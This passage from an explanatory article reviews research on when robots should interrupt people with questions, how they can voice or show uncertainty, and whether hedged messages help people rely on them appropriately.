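| Perceived workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the team explored 14% more ground than with fixed thresholds and 19% more than without alerts. Multiplying the averages suggests that the policy cut unsuccessful alerts from about nine to four per session, but successful ones only from about eight to seven. The differences in area, number of alerts, alert success and workload were statistically significant.

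The success rates may make the learned policy look somewhat better than it is. An alert counted as successful if the person intervened and the robot made progress before the next alert. The learned policy sent fewer alerts, so each had more time to succeed, about 56 seconds on average compared with 35. The larger explored area is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on how the researchers counted alerts.

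Perceived workload was highest when the robot never interrupted. Participants said that alerts spared them from constantly watching the robot while they checked photographs. A silent robot therefore also burdens people, which the simple rule doesn't account for. If people know that a robot will ask when it needs help, they can pay attention to something else.

The differences in trust were not statistically significant. Jim Boerkoel, a specialist in human-robot interaction, suggested to MIT Technology Review in 2017 that asking for help could build trust in the long term, but three ten-minute sessions are too short to test that. Jiang and colleagues think the thresholds may have scored slightly higher because they were predictable, since the alerts came when the robot had visibly stopped.

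Most participants were novices, and the study covered one kind of task in one environment. The method also depends on a quick measure of progress. It is easy to detect when a robot has stopped exploring, but a robot fetching the wrong wrench appears to be making progress until someone objects.

### What repeated interruptions cost

Under this rule, the robot weighs the burden of each question as if it were the only one. But frequent requests can cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. The best evidence for this comes from hospitals and clinics, where software and monitors interrupt staff all day.

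Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than a million electronic reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

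In a study by Ancker and colleagues, repetition and the number of reminders arriving at once seemed to lower clinicians' acceptance more than growing used to new reminders did. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, so there was no sign that clinicians were getting used to them. The study did not assign clinicians different numbers of reminders, so it can't prove that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Still, a robot that needs to know where its partner keeps the small wrench should probably store the answer instead of asking again the next morning.

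Fatigue can also make people ignore the alerts that matter. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of hospital research, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a security company's figures of 4,484 alerts a day for the average security team, 83% of them false alarms. Unlike a beeping monitor, a robot that asks a question usually waits for a reply, but a hurried person can still answer carelessly. In the wrench example, if frequent questions raised the share of wrong answers from zero to 20%, the average time lost per question would more than double, from 10 seconds to 22.

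The burden of asking also depends on whether anyone is free. Hospital delivery robots need people to load and unload them, so each delivery is in effect a request for help. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated such robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German hospital. One dispatch rule predicted how much staff time each delivery would need and chose the option with the least expected delay. Even so, 46% of its robot deliveries began when no transport worker was free, compared with 18% when the simulation assigned deliveries to robots at random.

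Siwek and Świetlicka then allowed a robot delivery only if available workers could support it. This halved calls to staff and reduced delays, mostly because the hospital used the robots less. Average delays were lowest when people carried everything themselves. A robot's request may therefore cause more delay than the robot prevents, even when the robot can do its own part of the job.

The same question can be harder for one person than for another. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a feeding robot that can ask its user how to pick up unfamiliar food. They trained a model to predict the workload of each question from its type and timing, using data from 106 people, including 14 with limited mobility. The robot accounted for the higher workload that questions placed on users with limited mobility.

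### Asking only what could change the plan

A robot can reduce interruptions by skipping questions that don't affect its plan and by observing what people do. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system for search-and-rescue drones with a separate mode for each approach.

In the first mode, a person gives a spoken command such as "Get the medicine from the box and deliver it to the person." A language model estimates how likely each detected object is to be the target. If several remain plausible, the drone can compare their sizes or distances, or ask. Once it has identified the target, it searches for routes and records which uncertain obstacles each route would pass through. It ignores obstacles that don't affect the choice of route.

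The drone then calculates which sequence of questions has the lowest expected penalty, counting 10 points for each interruption and 1 point for each object the person has to check. Asking about a fire and a net together adds 12 points. Asking about the fire alone adds 11, and a later question about the net would add another 11. Asking about the fire first therefore has a lower expected penalty only if the chance of needing the second question is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Otherwise the drone should ask about both in one interruption.

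Fang and colleagues report a 51.9% cut in "interaction cost", which here means the number of questions the drone asked, not the point costs above. In a real indoor test with three spoken commands, each planned five times, the drone asked an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 for a version that asked about every uncertainty. The average time in the same test fell by only 11%, from 13.4 to 11.8 seconds.

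Both versions completed all three commands, while a drone that never asked completed one. Many of the questions were therefore unnecessary for these commands. But asking about everything is an easy baseline to beat, and the study did not compare its method with another selective method, such as asking whenever confidence falls below a cutoff.

In the second mode, the drone works alongside a person without asking anything. It continuously estimates which task the person is heading for from their direction of movement and their distance to each task. If the probability it assigns to one task reaches 50%, the drone can change its own plan, joining the person if the task needs both of them or choosing a different task if the person can do it alone.

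In the physical test, the person drove a ground vehicle by remote control. The drone's top prediction for the person's next task was correct 95% of the time. The team finished in 20.6 seconds on average, 25.4% faster than with a drone that always went to the nearest unfinished task and ignored the person's movements.

The system chooses between the two modes by type of task, so a drone watching a person can't ask where they are going when their movements are ambiguous. If its belief stays below 50%, it keeps its current target or, if it has none, goes to the nearest remaining task. Fang and colleagues plan to let the drone switch from watching to asking when its confidence drops.

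## How a robot shows or states its doubt

When a robot decides to share a doubt with its partner, it has to express the doubt in a form the partner can use. Suppose a person asks for "the wrench", and the robot estimates a probability of 0.55 that they mean the small wrench and 0.45 that they mean the large one. The table shows eight ways the robot could express this doubt.

| Form | What the robot says or does | What the person can do with it |
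|---|---|---|
| General hedge | "I might have this wrong." | Check the result, without knowing what to look for |
| Probability | "There's a 55% chance that you want the small wrench." | Decide whether to step in, if the figure is accurate |
| Named alternatives | "The small wrench or the large one?" | Answer in a word |
| Missing fact | "I don't know what size the bolt is." | Give the size, or just name the wrench |
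| Precise description | "I've picked up the small wrench from beside the vice." | Compare it with what they meant |
| Pause | The arm stops above the bench. | Wait, or ask what is wrong |
| Gaze | The camera turns to one wrench, then the other, then the person. | See which objects are in question and point to one |
| Hesitant movement | The arm reaches for the small wrench, stops and draws back. | Object before the gripper closes |

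If a robot doesn't know which of two wrenches to bring, naming both probably gets the quickest answer, provided one of them is right. Saying that it doesn't know the bolt's size allows for answers beyond those two wrenches. If the person replies that the bolt is 10 mm, the robot can work out which wrench to bring now and for the next bolt of that size, but only if it knows which wrenches fit which bolts.

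A precise description is the only form in the table that works when the robot hasn't detected any doubt. A robot that is 97% sure of the wrong wrench won't hedge, ask or slow down, but if it routinely reports what it picked up, the person can still check. The report comes after the choice, so it suits actions that are easy to undo. In the puzzle game, Poelitz and colleagues found that detailed descriptions and hedges both made people rate the Worker's moves as less likely to be correct, but only hedges made the Worker seem less confident.

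### Turning a probability into words

Words such as "likely" sound more natural than percentages, but the listener has to guess what probability they stand for. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, tested this with 297 people online. Participants read sentences about a car journey, such as "It is almost certain that you avoid the collision with another car", and gave each one a percentage. Some participants read "your autonomous vehicle" instead of "you". Participants also chose a phrase to match a given percentage.

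A statistical model given only the phrase predicted a participant's percentage exactly about half the time, and to within 10 points about 80% of the time. Its root-mean-square error was still about 22 points, so some predictions must have been far off. Predicting the phrase from the percentage was harder, and the model was right about 25% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing among the 16 phrases. Bartneck and Moltchanova conclude that only the distinction between above and below 50% seems reliable.

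If a robot says that a person "probably" wants the small wrench, the person learns that the small wrench is the more likely choice, but not whether the chance is 60% or 90%. That difference can decide whether checking is worth the time.

Some participants may also have confused how probable an event was with how certain the speaker was. "There is almost no chance" expresses a low probability with great certainty. When the question was about certainty, the model's best prediction for "probably not" was 30% in a sentence about the journey and 70% without any context. The researchers suspect that the negative wording confused people. They advise against negative phrases and recommend giving a number along with the words. A robot should also say which event the number refers to, as in the table, because "I'm 55% sure" doesn't tell the person what the robot is unsure of.

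The answers differed little between good and bad outcomes, which is surprising for sentences about collisions. But nobody in the study was riding in a vehicle, and the researchers acknowledge that people in a moving car might answer differently. Their main aim was to help robotics researchers explain risks to the public, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a robot should talk to its passengers.

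### Tracing a doubt to its source

A robot may be unsure which wrench to fetch because it misheard a word, because a rag is in the way or because the instruction fits both wrenches. The person can help in each case, but in a different way. *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction* (Pejsa et al., 2014) describes a system that tracks such causes. The paper's Assistant was an animated talking head outside its owner's office that greeted visitors and handled messages and meetings.

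For each thing it was unsure about, the Assistant stored a record with three parts:

u = (X, H(X), U)

Each record of the system's doubt has three parts. X is the quantity in question, such as whether a visitor is on the owner's calendar. H(X) is the entropy of the system's belief about X, and U is a list of other records that may explain the doubt. Because those records have the same three parts, the system can trace a doubt about an answer back to a doubt about who spoke.

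In a demonstration, two visitors arrived and the Assistant asked whether one of them was John. One said yes. The Assistant recognised the word but could not tell who had spoken because the visitors were standing too close together. It told them so and asked which one was John. The visitors moved apart before answering, which made their reply easier to locate. They would have had no reason to move if the Assistant had only repeated its question.

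The Assistant used words only when it was its turn to speak. While listening, it changed its facial expression and posture, for example to look bewildered or as if it were straining to hear. Such a system is often unsure of something, so rules limited what it showed. Doubts about people in the conversation came before doubts about bystanders, and basic problems, such as whether someone was trying to talk to the Assistant at all, came before problems of meaning. It showed each doubt only once per listening turn.

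The robot used its gaze to show whether it needed the visitors' help. When it asked which visitor was John, it looked from one to the other. When it said the owner was probably running late, it looked confused but turned its eyes away, because the visitors couldn't resolve that doubt. A robot at a workbench could make the same distinction by turning its camera towards the person only when it needed an answer.

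Pejsa and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and designed the demonstration to show the rules working. They did not test whether visitors understood the signals. They report that even subtle changes to an expression could alter what it seemed to mean.

### Giving the reason for a failure

When a robot can't finish a task, the reason is often what its partner most needs to know. *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, by Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, describes a robot that builds explanations from its action scripts. Before acting, the robot checks that it knows how to perform the action, that the person has the authority to request it and that the script's conditions hold. If a check fails, or an error occurs during the action, the robot can report that as the reason.

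In one study, 100 people watched videos of a robot that failed to "prepare the product". Each participant saw four failures, explained with one of four sentence patterns, and chose a remedy from five options after each. The least informative pattern named only the step that had failed: "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product." Another gave the reason instead: "I cannot prepare the product because the scale is occupied."

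People who heard no reason for the failure were significantly worse at choosing the right remedy than every other group. Longer explanations that gave both the failed step and the reason did not lead to significantly better choices than the reason alone. So if the gripper keeps slipping, "the wrench is flat against the plate" is more useful to a partner than "I can't pick up the wrench".

A specific reason may matter less when the failure is easy to see. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve picture puzzles with a robot that sometimes failed on purpose by missing a piece it tried to pick up, putting a piece in the wrong place or freezing. After a failure, the robot carried on in silence, apologised that "something might have gone wrong" and invited the person to make any fixes, or explained exactly what had happened. When it explained,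 it also corrected a missed or misplaced piece itself.

When the robot missed or misplaced a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged a problem than if it stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague and specific messages, even though the specific one came with a repair. The participants could see the puzzle, so a vague apology was enough to direct their attention to it. In the videos Thielstrom and colleagues used, by contrast, the robot just stopped, and its words were the main clue to the cause.

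A robot's silence could also make people doubt themselves. One participant said a misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Someone handed the wrong wrench without comment might similarly wonder whether they asked for the right one.

### Choosing a request the listener will understand

A robot can identify exactly what help it needs but still ask for it unclearly. For example, "Hand me the white leg" is ambiguous if there are two white table legs in the room. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) addressed this problem with a team of robots that assembled IKEA tables. The robots already had a model for interpreting people's commands, which estimated how well a sentence fitted each possible action and object. Inverse semantics runs this model in reverse. The robot starts from the action it wants the person to take, generates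 possible requests from a small grammar, and uses the model to predict how a listener would interpret each one.

In simplified form, the score of a request is

score = fit to the intended action / sum of its fits to all possible actions

Suppose one white leg is on a black table and another is on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. "Give me the white leg" might have a fit of 0.9 for either leg, so its score is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. Adding "that is on the black table" might reduce the fit to 0.8 for the intended leg and 0.1 for the other, which gives a score of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, so the robot chooses the longer request. A method based only on the fit to the intended action would choose the shorter one, because in this model each added phrase can lower the fit but never raise it.

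Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online. Participants saw a picture of a scene and a request, then picked which of five videos showed the action the robot was asking for.

| How the robot worded the request | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plea | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best fit to the intended action | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
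| Prediction of the listener's interpretation | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | A full sentence naming the leg, its place and where to put it | 94% |

The plea did no better than chance (20%). Predicting the listener's interpretation worked significantly better than considering only the fit, but still far worse than human-written sentences. Many of the errors came from a limited vocabulary. For example, people confused the leg "near" the table with the leg "under" it. A current language model could propose many more wordings, but the robot would still need to check how many objects each one fits.

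Sixteen people worked on their own assembly task while the robots built a table nearby and called for help when something went wrong. For half of the participants, the robots said only "Please help me." For the others, they used inverse semantics. People made no mistake in 78% of interventions with inverse semantics, compared with 57% with the plain request, a statistically significant difference. They also rated the robots that used inverse semantics as better at communicating their needs. Help other than handing over parts took 25 seconds instead of 33, and people eventually satisfied 80% of requests instead of 70%, but neither difference was significant.

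The physical test in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* compares the targeted requests only with a plea that contains no information, which is easy to improve on. Experimenters also had to step in or restart software 39 times during the trials, in which the robots made 102 requests for help. About half of those requests were for the person to hand over a part, which people found difficult even after practice. Clearer wording can't solve that problem, but the researchers suggest that a robot could instead ask the person to put the part on the floor nearby.

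The robots couldn't answer when a participant asked what they meant, so each request had to be clear on its own. A later method, *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans*, lets the robot also identify an object by where it used to be. That could help if someone has moved the small wrench but remembers it was beside the vice.

Likewise, if a robot is asking about two wrenches, "The small one or the large one?" is clear only if the person can see the difference. If the wrenches look alike from where the person is standing, the robot would do better to refer to their positions.

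### Movement that reflects confidence

A robot arm without a voice can show doubt by the way it moves. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, tested this with an arm that picked up puzzle pieces and placed them in numbered boxes according to spoken instructions in German. After each word, the system updated the probability that the speaker meant each piece. Its confidence in its choice of piece was the difference between the two highest probabilities.

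The robot moved faster when it was more confident and waited longer over a piece when it was less confident:

waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two wrenches, confidence is 0.10 and the robot would wait 2.7 seconds. With 0.97 and 0.03, it would wait about 0.2 seconds. The speaker can use the wait to correct the robot before it makes a mistake, even if they don't recognise the delay as a sign of doubt.

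Hough and Schlangen compared this robot with one that had the same maximum speed for every action and always waited 1.5 seconds. Both robots changed course when the speaker corrected them. Twelve students watched videos of the two robots and, after each piece, rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot understood its task and how confident it was in its decisions. The analysis left out one student who didn't follow the instructions.

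The students' ratings of confidence correlated with the system's own measure at 0.73 for the robot with variable movement and 0.40 for the other robot. Squaring these figures shows that the system's confidence accounted for about 53% of the variation in ratings for the first robot and 16% for the second. Ratings of understanding followed the system's measure closely for both robots, probably because observers could hear the corrections and see the robot change course.

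The students could therefore judge the degree of doubt as well as its presence, at least in these videos. The evidence is thin, with 88 ratings for each robot from 11 people who each rated the same eight clips. The students also had nothing to do except watch, whereas someone tightening a bolt might not notice that the arm was moving more slowly than usual, or might not know its usual speed. This method also makes the arm reach faster for the wrong wrench when the system is confident in that choice.

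### Pauses, glances and retreats

A pause on its own is easy to misread. When the puzzle robot in Tabatabaei and colleagues' study froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, some participants took it for normal processing time, while another described an awkward wait for something to happen. Explaining the freeze afterwards did not significantly change trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduced trust by drawing attention to a failure people had barely noticed, but their statistical tests do not support this.

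Bector and colleagues tried to make different kinds of doubt recognisable by combining pauses with other movements. They describe an arm's motion by its speed towards or away from an object and its speed around the object. Approaching shows commitment to the task, while moving around the object at a constant distance shows that the robot is gathering information. They created four animations of an arm reaching for the same object and asked 55 people to label each one.

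| Intended state | Main features of the movement | People who chose the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | Sideways shifts of view during the approach, two pauses | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | Slow approach, five pauses, three retreats of 5 cm | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | 38 of 55 |

Participants chose the intended label most often for each movement. The results may overstate how recognisable the movements are, because participants saw all four together with a list that included all four labels and could work out some answers by elimination. Before seeing the list, they most often described the hesitant arm as "confused", which fits a robot that can't decide between two wrenches.

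Thirteen people mistook the curious arm for a hesitant one, and 14 mistook the hesitant arm for a fearful one. These mistakes matter because each state calls for a different response from a partner. A person can leave a curious robot to finish looking, but a hesitant one may need an answer. A partner who mistakes hesitation for fear might look for a hazard when the robot only needs to be told which wrench to choose.

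The researchers also changed one feature at a time and asked people which version expressed the state more strongly. The number of retreats had the clearest effect on hesitation. 54 people chose the version with five retreats, and one person chose the version with a single retreat. Longer pauses and a slower approach also made the arm look more hesitant. A larger sideways or vertical shift of view made it look more curious, but longer pauses did not. A robot that is checking two wrenches for itself should therefore visibly look from one to the other instead of just stopping.

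The five pauses in the hesitant movement add up to more than eight seconds, so the movement may delay the task almost as much as a ten-second question and still leave the person to guess what the robot needs. Designers created the movements, and Bector and colleagues have yet to link them to a robot's actual uncertainty or test them with a person working beside a physical arm.

A robot with a voice can combine movement with speech. It could slow down as soon as two wrenches seem equally likely, then ask "the small one or the large one?" if the person doesn't react. The Assistant similarly looked bewildered while listening and then asked a question. Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, add tone of voice and light to the possible signals, but warn that people may find a robot uncanny if it imitates human doubt too closely.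 For an arm with no face, a light on each of the two wrenches might be clearer than a shiver.

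## Whether people decide better when the robot expresses doubt

A robot that says "I might have this wrong" will probably make its partner more cautious, but caution helps only if the partner directs it at the robot's mistakes. Suppose a robot hands over 100 tools, 60 of them right, and its partner accepts 80% but can't tell right from wrong. The partner accepts 48 right tools and 32 wrong ones. If the robot hedges every time and the partner accepts only half, those numbers fall to 30 right and 20 wrong. The partner accepts 12 fewer wrong tools but also rejects 18 more right ones, so the number of correct decisions drops from 56 to 50.

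Appropriate reliance means accepting the robot's judgement when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a robot and still use it because no other help is available, or trust it and still check its work.

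Trust ratings can change without any change in how well people do the task. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared a more responsive robot with a less responsive one in a study of 24 people. The more responsive robot received an average trust score of 67, compared with 39 for the other. People's accuracy on the task was 66% with the more responsive robot and 60% with the less responsive one. The difference in accuracy was not significant, although a study this small could easily miss a modest one.

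Improving how people rely on AI advice is harder than changing how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that measured appropriate reliance directly. They found that an intervention such as an explanation helped in seven, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

### The same moves with five different messages

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges and descriptions with recordings from their puzzle game. The 210 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, took the Helper's point of view and saw the target pattern and the conversation up to one of the Worker's replies. They rated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction.

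Each participant saw one of five versions of the recordings. The Worker's moves were the same in all five, and only its messages or the view of its board changed.

| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 1 point |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 22 points |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% | 37 points |
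| Description, with hedges where the model's entropy was high | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Original message and the Worker's board | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description let them compare the piece the Worker described with the one the Helper had asked for. As a result, they accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often and right moves about as often as before.

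Well-aimed hedges cut the acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, but they also cut the acceptance of right moves by five points. Participants who read these hedges judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. The evidence for this extra benefit is weaker than the evidence for the description's benefit, because the drop in accepted wrong moves was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

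The hedges also changed what participants did when they didn't accept a move. With hedges, they chose to give a more specific instruction after 17% of replies, compared with 11% when they had only the description. In a live game, such an instruction might have cleared up the misunderstanding.

Part of the improvement came from moves without a hedge. The researchers hedged only about half of the wrong moves, but participants also accepted fewer of the other wrong moves, 37% instead of 51%. Reading a few expressions of doubt may have led participants to compare the remaining descriptions more carefully.

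### Hedging without the right answers

No robot could have produced the 36% figure, because Poelitz and colleagues used the right answers to decide which moves to hedge. They hedged 36 wrong moves and no right ones. A robot that knew which of its choices were wrong could reconsider them before presenting them to anyone.

To test hedges that a robot could place by itself, the researchers added one whenever the entropy of the model's reported belief about the pieces exceeded 1.34 nats. This rule flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges were on mistakes. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because the Worker was wrong on about 64% of the moves in the study.

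The model's belief was a worse guide in these recordings, where its AUROC was 0.5 (chance), than across all the puzzle games, where it was 0.65. The 50% figure therefore shows how people respond to hedges that carry almost no information. A robot with a better signal might achieve between 50% and 36%, but the experiment didn't test one.

Acceptance of the 13 right moves that the entropy rule flagged fell from 87% with a description alone to 49% with a hedge. Acceptance of the wrong moves that the rule missed rose from 56% to 62%. A person who has heard a robot express doubt may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. These subsets are small, and the overall difference between the entropy-based hedges and the description alone was not statistically significant. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good, which is plausible, but their data don't establish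 this.

Whether a badly aimed hedge does harm also depends on how often the robot is right. If p is the share of moves that are right, then

correct decisions = p × (right moves accepted) + (1 − p) × (wrong moves rejected)

The next table applies the experiment's acceptance rates to two robots, counting any response other than acceptance as a rejection. It assumes that people would accept a more accurate robot's moves at the same rates, though in practice they would probably accept more.

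| Version | Robot right 36% of the time | Robot right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 42% | 68% |
| Precise description | 56% | 71% |
| Description and well-aimed hedges | 67% | 72% |
| Description and entropy-based hedges | 54% | 58% |
| Reject everything | 64% | 20% |
| Accept everything | 36% | 80% |

With a robot as unreliable as the one in the study, a person who rejected every move would do almost as well as one who saw hedges only on the wrong moves. With a robot that is right 80% of the time, entropy-based hedges would lead to worse decisions than the original messages, because most of the moves that people rejected would be right. A precise description of what the robot has picked up improves on the original message in both cases and carries much less risk. Routinely giving that description looks like the better choice for a robot that is poor at detecting its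 own errors.

The experiment has other limits. Participants judged recordings and only reported what they would do, so their choices had no effect on the game. They had not written the instructions, whereas a real Helper knows what their own instructions meant. The Worker was a program that moved pictures of puzzle pieces. Someone standing beside a robot arm can often see which wrench it is holding, and participants who could see the board did well without any hedges. No version combined the board with hedges, so it is unclear how much a hedge adds when the mistake is visible.

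### When people can check for themselves

In an older experiment on medical questions, hedges helped people even though they were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no questions that few people would know the answer to. Some participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that".

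These hedges reduced how often people gave the same answer as the AI from 81% to 75%. The figures that Kim and colleagues published show that accuracy rose significantly, from 64% to 73%, although Poelitz and colleagues say the study found that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

| Accuracy when the AI was | No hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 90% | 78% |
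| Wrong | 33% | 48% | 65% |

The hedges in the experiment probably worked because the AI was wrong half the time, so extra caution was often justified, and because participants could look things up. Those in the group with first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. In the puzzle study, participants who couldn't see the board had no independent way to check a move, so a misplaced hedge mostly made them miss correct moves. A robot's vague doubt about a wrench is likewise more useful if the person can read the size stamped on the handle.

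Even with hedges, people did no better than those without AI, who got 74% right. The hedges mostly undid the damage from the AI's wrong answers. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but it seems like") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The same experiment shows why trust is a poor measure of success. Participants who read first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges, but they gave fewer wrong answers.

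### Physical robots that sound unsure

Few recent experiments have varied how much doubt a physical robot expresses and then measured people's decisions. *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) did so with 40 Swedish high-school students and Furhat, a tabletop robot with an animated face. Each student answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, heard the robot argue for its answer and then gave a final answer. On four of the questions, the robot sounded certain, neutral or uncertain. To express uncertainty, it spoke more slowly, paused, tilted its head and used phrases such as "I might be wrong".

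When students had initially disagreed with the robot on these questions, 94% (17 of 18) changed to its answer if it sounded certain, 83% (19 of 23) if it sounded neutral and 71% (10 of 14) if it sounded uncertain. The difference between certain and uncertain was statistically significant, though the counts are small.

The robot was right on all four of these questions, so the students who resisted it kept wrong answers. On two other questions the robot argued for the wrong answer in a neutral voice, and students who had first disagreed switched to its answer in 34 of 45 cases. Because the robot never sounded unsure when it was wrong, the experiment can't show whether doubt would have protected them. It does show that people respond to a physical robot's expressed doubt, and that this can leave them with a wrong answer.

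The students seemed to judge each statement separately. How certain the robot had sounded on earlier questions made no significant difference to how they responded when it was wrong. This is encouraging for a robot that expresses doubt only when it has reason to, because saying "I'm not sure" once may not make people distrust everything it says later.

Other studies with physical robots measure people's opinions of the robot. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, people also rated a robot as more intelligent when it admitted a failure. The admissions came after the mistakes, and the study did not measure whether admitting failure led to better decisions.

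### Errors and suspicion

A robot that doesn't express its doubts may still lose its partner's confidence once its mistakes show. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people react to such mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper said the same things to all of them, but it gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half and stayed still with the rest.

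The robot Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds of conversation and joint decisions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments. The researchers measured activity at the front of the brain, oxytocin in saliva, survey ratings of trust and how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half once the errors began.

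Among participants with the expressive robot, those with higher oxytocin during the errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. Oxytocin seemed to accompany suspicion here, although people often associate it with affection. This correlation comes from exploratory analyses, and hormone levels do not measure suspicion directly.

Drexel University's announcement also quotes Krueger as saying that a charming robot is penalised more heavily for its mistakes. In their own account of the same study, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that errors reduced trust and the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded.

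Pepper never admitted doubt, so the experiment provides little evidence about robots that do. It also cannot show whether people decided better, because they chose items for a desert island and ranked paintings, tasks with no correct answer. Ignoring an illogical argument may have been the sensible response.

### Is a robot that admits doubt safer?

Admitting doubt makes a robot safer only if the doubt is accurate and the person notices it, understands it, and can supply the answer.

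Accuracy is the weakest of these for current models in tasks like the puzzle game. People also tend to act on a robot's self-assessment without knowing how accurate it is. In Conlon and colleagues' driving study, they followed confidence labels even when the labels were random. If a robot brings the right medicine but says it isn't sure, the person may put it back and take the wrong one. Experience might correct some of this. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. Someone who works with the same robot for months may learn how reliable its expressions of doubt are, but the experiments above were too short to test that.

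People readily notice written doubt when they have nothing else to do. In the puzzle study, a hedge on a wrong move reduced the Worker's apparent confidence from 87 to 36 out of 100. Subtler signals must counter people's tendency to see robots as confident. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants rated a robot as more confident than a person who performed identically (54 versus 46 on average). Slow responses reduced the robot's apparent confidence more than the person's, which suggests that a pause can convey doubt.

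A robot that gives no signal may leave people more confident than they should be. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), 210 people watched videos of robots and predicted what each would do next. Without any signal, they were right only about 14% of the time, yet they reported moderate confidence. They were less confident when the robot's signals conflicted, for example when its movement and words suggested different things. A robot that says "I'm not sure" while reaching briskly for the wrench could confuse people in the same way.

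People can notice a hedge and still misread it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", and relied on 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". But they relied on 84% of answers that began "It's most likely", the same rate as for "I am sure it's". People may therefore rely on a robot's "most likely" as much as on "I am sure", even when it is meant to express moderate doubt.

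People can also misread the reason for a hedge. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, most said it couldn't answer the question, but a few thought it wanted to avoid liability or seem more human. Someone who hears a robot's hedge as a routine disclaimer has little reason to check the wrench. A robot could say more about what might go wrong. The materials for *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) include an example in which a robot estimates that it will succeed three times out of five and warns that it may drop the can onto the counter. From this, the person can judge how likely the robot is to fail and what to watch for.

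Even a warning that people understand helps them little if they don't know the answer either. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high. But their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

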